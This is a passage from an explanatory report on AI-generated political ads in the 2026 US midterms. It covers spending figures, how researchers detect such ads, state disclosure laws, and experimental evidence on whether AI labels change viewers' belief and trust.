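The group had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 campaign. After the midterms, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at $187 million. If that figure continues the same series, advertisers spent about $50 million on AI ads in the last three weeks or so. AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) puts spending on Senate races alone at $463 million in the two weeks to October 11.

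In September, unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the AI ads but 78 percent of the spending. Spending averaged roughly $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled ad.

Disclaimers also became less common as the election approached. Based on the percentages, about 51 ads had a disclaimer in September and about 59 in October. The list grew by 56 ads, so only about eight of the additions had one, even though the 90-day and 60-day windows had opened by then. Some of the added ads may have first run earlier in the year, and the group may have changed how it coded older ads.

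Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81 percent of the ads in the October count and accounted for 88 percent of the spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Strict enforcement of the labelling laws would therefore affect mainly Republicans, whatever the officials' motives.

### How researchers detect AI ads

The Wesleyan researchers look for ads with an AI disclaimer, follow news reports about AI ads, and use information from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising. Their coders also flag ads that look AI-made, and the team then confirms them. The spending figures are AdImpact's estimates.

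A search for disclaimers will find labelled ads, but an unlabelled ad gets onto the list only if somebody notices that it uses AI. The true share of AI ads without a disclaimer is therefore probably higher than 73 percent.

In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz said the group catches "the obvious deepfakes" but misses subtler uses. His example of an obvious one was an ad in the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. The coders look mainly for AI visuals, so they would find a cloned voice over ordinary footage much harder to spot.

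The count also excludes campaign posts that aren't ads. Fans made many of the AI videos that helped Spencer Pratt's campaign in California, and Pratt shared them on his own accounts, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Videos like these can reach a large audience without any ad spending for AdImpact to record.

### Why an unlabelled ad may be lawful

The 73 percent figure is not a rate of lawbreaking, because the researchers count any ad made even partly with AI and not every state requires a label on all such ads. Rogelberg notes that the AI content can be anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a copy of a candidate. An AI-made handshake needs a label in Wisconsin but not in Louisiana.

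AI ads ran in 34 states, but only 30 states have an election-specific law that is at least partly enforceable, so at least four of the 34 had no such law. Even in a state with a law, an ad might have run outside the law's pre-election window or concerned a congressional race the law didn't cover.

Texas has no rule requiring labels on AI ads, only a 30-day ban on deceptive deepfakes, so a missing label there does not show that a campaign broke a disclosure rule. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate, ran an ad in the state in which an AI version of James Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender.

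In New York, the main dispute is over satire. Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor ran a 43-second video in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani walk through a park and make themselves look bad. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August about AI in Blakeman's ads, Goldin reported. New York's law exempts satire and parody. 404 Media reported that Blakeman seemed to be relying on that exemption when he said of his AI ads, "People find it humorous."

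Nobody appears to have published a study of how many campaigns obeyed the law. Such a study would require checking each ad's state, race, date and content against the right statute.

### Comparing states with and without a law

No published study appears to compare labelling in states with and without a disclosure law, either. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) link the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws. That is plausible, but unlabelled ads also ran in Kentucky and New York, which have disclosure laws.

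Michigan's AI ads in 2026 were mostly over-the-top satire, and State Representative Matthew Bierlein, a Republican who co-sponsored the state's law, credits it for the lack of realistic fakes, according to Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*. He may be right, but campaigns in states without such a law also made comic AI ads, perhaps because people share them more.

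A simple comparison of the Wesleyan figures by state could mislead. The researchers search for disclaimers, so they will find more AI ads in states that require disclaimers. This could make a disclosure law seem to encourage the use of AI. States with laws may also differ from other states in how close their races are and which national groups advertise there.

A better study would follow the same advertiser across several states, or compare ads in one state before and after its law took effect. Tennessee would suit the before-and-after comparison because its labelling rule took effect on July 1, 2026, in the middle of the campaign.

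### Whether a label lowers belief

The largest directly relevant experiments used still images. In two experiments for *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed a total of 7,579 Americans misleading AI-made images presented as social media posts. Some people saw no label, some saw a label explaining how the image was made, and others saw a warning that the content might mislead them.

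Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. But labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on how likely people said they were to share or engage with the post.

Most state-required wording, such as California's, is of this kind, though Colorado's is closer to a warning. If the results carry over to campaign videos, a supporter who reads California's label may doubt the video and still share it, possibly in a cropped copy without the label.

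The experiments can't show how often that happens. Participants answered survey questions about sharing with the label in front of them and nothing else to distract them. They might scroll past the same label on a phone.

Labels can also reduce belief in true information. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), also published in PNAS Nexus, Altay and Gilardi asked 4,976 people in the United States and Britain about news headlines. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

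Participants tended to assume that an AI-labelled headline was entirely the work of AI, with no human supervision. Voters may make a similar mistake about an ad that uses AI for one background shot.

The results for headlines don't fully apply to deepfakes. An AI system can write an accurate headline, so an AI label is weak evidence that the headline is false. A label on a video of a candidate confessing to bribery is much stronger evidence that the confession never happened, so viewers are right to become more doubtful. The results apply better to the ad in which Talarico's AI double reads his real posts.

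### The effect on the candidate who runs the ad

*In Disclaimers We Trust* (2024), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports an experiment on state-required AI labels. People who saw the labels thought less of the candidate who had made the ad, including when the ad attacked an opponent. AI ads were still rare at the time, so voters in 2026 may have reacted less strongly to the labels.

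In a later experiment, the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants used a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The researchers made two versions with the same script, one with no AI content and one that used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups watched each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

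When the notice appeared, approval of the message "declined sharply", and viewers paid more attention to the ad and examined it more critically. The notice reduced trust even in the version that contained no AI, so viewers were reacting to the label and not to anything artificial in the picture. People who knew more about technology were less likely to report a loss of trust.

The foundation represents people who make political ads for a living, and its director of advocacy presented the results as a warning to legislators. The magazine didn't report the sample size or how far approval fell. The study's notice also uses the word "manipulated", which suggests a trick. New York's required label includes that word, but California's and Florida's don't, so they might do less harm.

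The experiment also tested only a candidate's AI version of himself, delivering a message he had approved. It therefore shows how a label can hurt an honest advertiser, but not whether the same label would protect an opponent from a fabricated confession. In that case, legislators would want the advertiser's approval to drop sharply.

By contrast, an industry experiment by MediaScience, a research company, tested four kinds of AI label on video ads and found no decline on any measure of the ads' performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. Viewers became more aware that AI had made the ads. These seem to have been commercial ads, and people may not mind AI in a soft drink ad because they never took it for a factual record. They expect more from a candidate. In an October 2026 poll by the consultants' foundation, 84 percent of likely voters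 said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI even to imitate its own candidate's voice, and 95 percent said the same about faking an opponent saying something he never said, Greenwood reported.

If voters do punish a labelled ad, a campaign has a reason to leave the label off. It can weigh the likely loss of trust against a fine of about $1,000 that it may never have to pay.

### Whether viewers notice the label

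In the mock mayoral ad, a disclaimer in larger type measurably reduced trust, but many viewers didn't notice the one in smaller type. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the New York University center, told Jackson that voters typically don't notice disclaimers in ads, and he doubted that AI-specific laws make much difference.

In September, labelled ads received 22 percent of the spending on AI ads. If we assume that spending buys views at the same rate for every ad and that half of viewers notice a label when there is one, viewers would learn about the AI from a label in only roughly 11 percent of viewings of AI ads. Even if everyone noticed every label, the figure would be only 22 percent. Some viewers would recognise the AI without a label.

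Requiring larger type would improve the labels that campaigns do use, but it would also increase the burden on honest advertisers and make a law harder to defend against free speech objections.

### Fakes that influence people who know they are fake

Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that viewers will discount a video once they know it is fake. Travis Ridout, another co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may recognise an AI ad and still absorb its misinformation. This was his opinion rather than a project measurement, but some experimental evidence supports it.

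In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first received a warning that the video was fake. Many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

This resembles the problem in campaigns, but the person in the video was not a politician whom participants already liked or disliked. Loyal supporters might dismiss a fake confession that opponents might welcome. Each of the three experiments also had fewer than 300 participants, and none measured votes.

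Repeated exposure could make labels less effective. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that people rated a false headline as more accurate if they had seen it before, even when it came with a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. A voter who repeatedly sees a labelled deepfake may remember the accusation better than the label. In most label experiments, people see each item once and answer questions immediately, so the results probably overstate how well a label works by election day.

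An ad can also influence voters who don't believe the scene is real. Someone who saw the AI video of Rebecca Cooke may know that she never promised to profit from corruption and still associate her with corruption. Cartoons and impressions work the same way. A label does little to prevent this because the viewer already knows the video is fake.

The power of deepfake videos in particular is easy to overestimate. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, tested invented political scandals on 5,750 Americans. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed the scandal, but people were about as likely to believe it from an audio recording or a written headline. Video generators have improved a great deal since the researchers made their clips, so video may now have an advantage over audio and text. Brennen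 thinks political ads of any kind rarely change voters' minds about candidates.

### Unlabelled fakes beside labelled ones

If voters get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may assume that a video without one is real. Psychologists call a similar reaction to fact-checks the *implied truth effect*. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines, marked only some of the false ones as false, and asked people which headlines they would consider sharing.

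| What people saw | Would share false headlines marked "false" | Would share unmarked false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| No marks on any headline | – | 29.8% |
| "False" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "False" on some false headlines and "true" on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The marks made people less willing to share the headlines that had them, but more willing to share the false headlines that the researchers had left unmarked. When the researchers also marked true headlines as true, that side effect disappeared, probably because people no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check.

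Nobody has shown that AI disclaimers had this effect in the midterms. It depends on voters expecting fakes to carry labels, and many may not have expected them, since about three in four of the known AI ads were unlabelled. If nearly every ordinary campaign labelled its AI ads, a group that ignored the law could find it easier to pass off a fake as real footage.

A reliable mark on real recordings would be the equivalent of marking true headlines. Content Credentials could provide one, but only if platforms stopped removing them and showed them to viewers.

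Ridout warned of the opposite reaction, in which some voters conclude, "I don't know what to believe anymore," and stop believing anything. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Jackson that politicians caught on a genuine recording can use the existence of fakes to deny it, an advantage researchers call the *liar's dividend*.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues (2024) tested such denials on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend*. Politicians regained some support by falsely calling a written report of a scandal misinformation, but the tactic mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, so politicians may now find it easier to persuade people that a real recording is fake.
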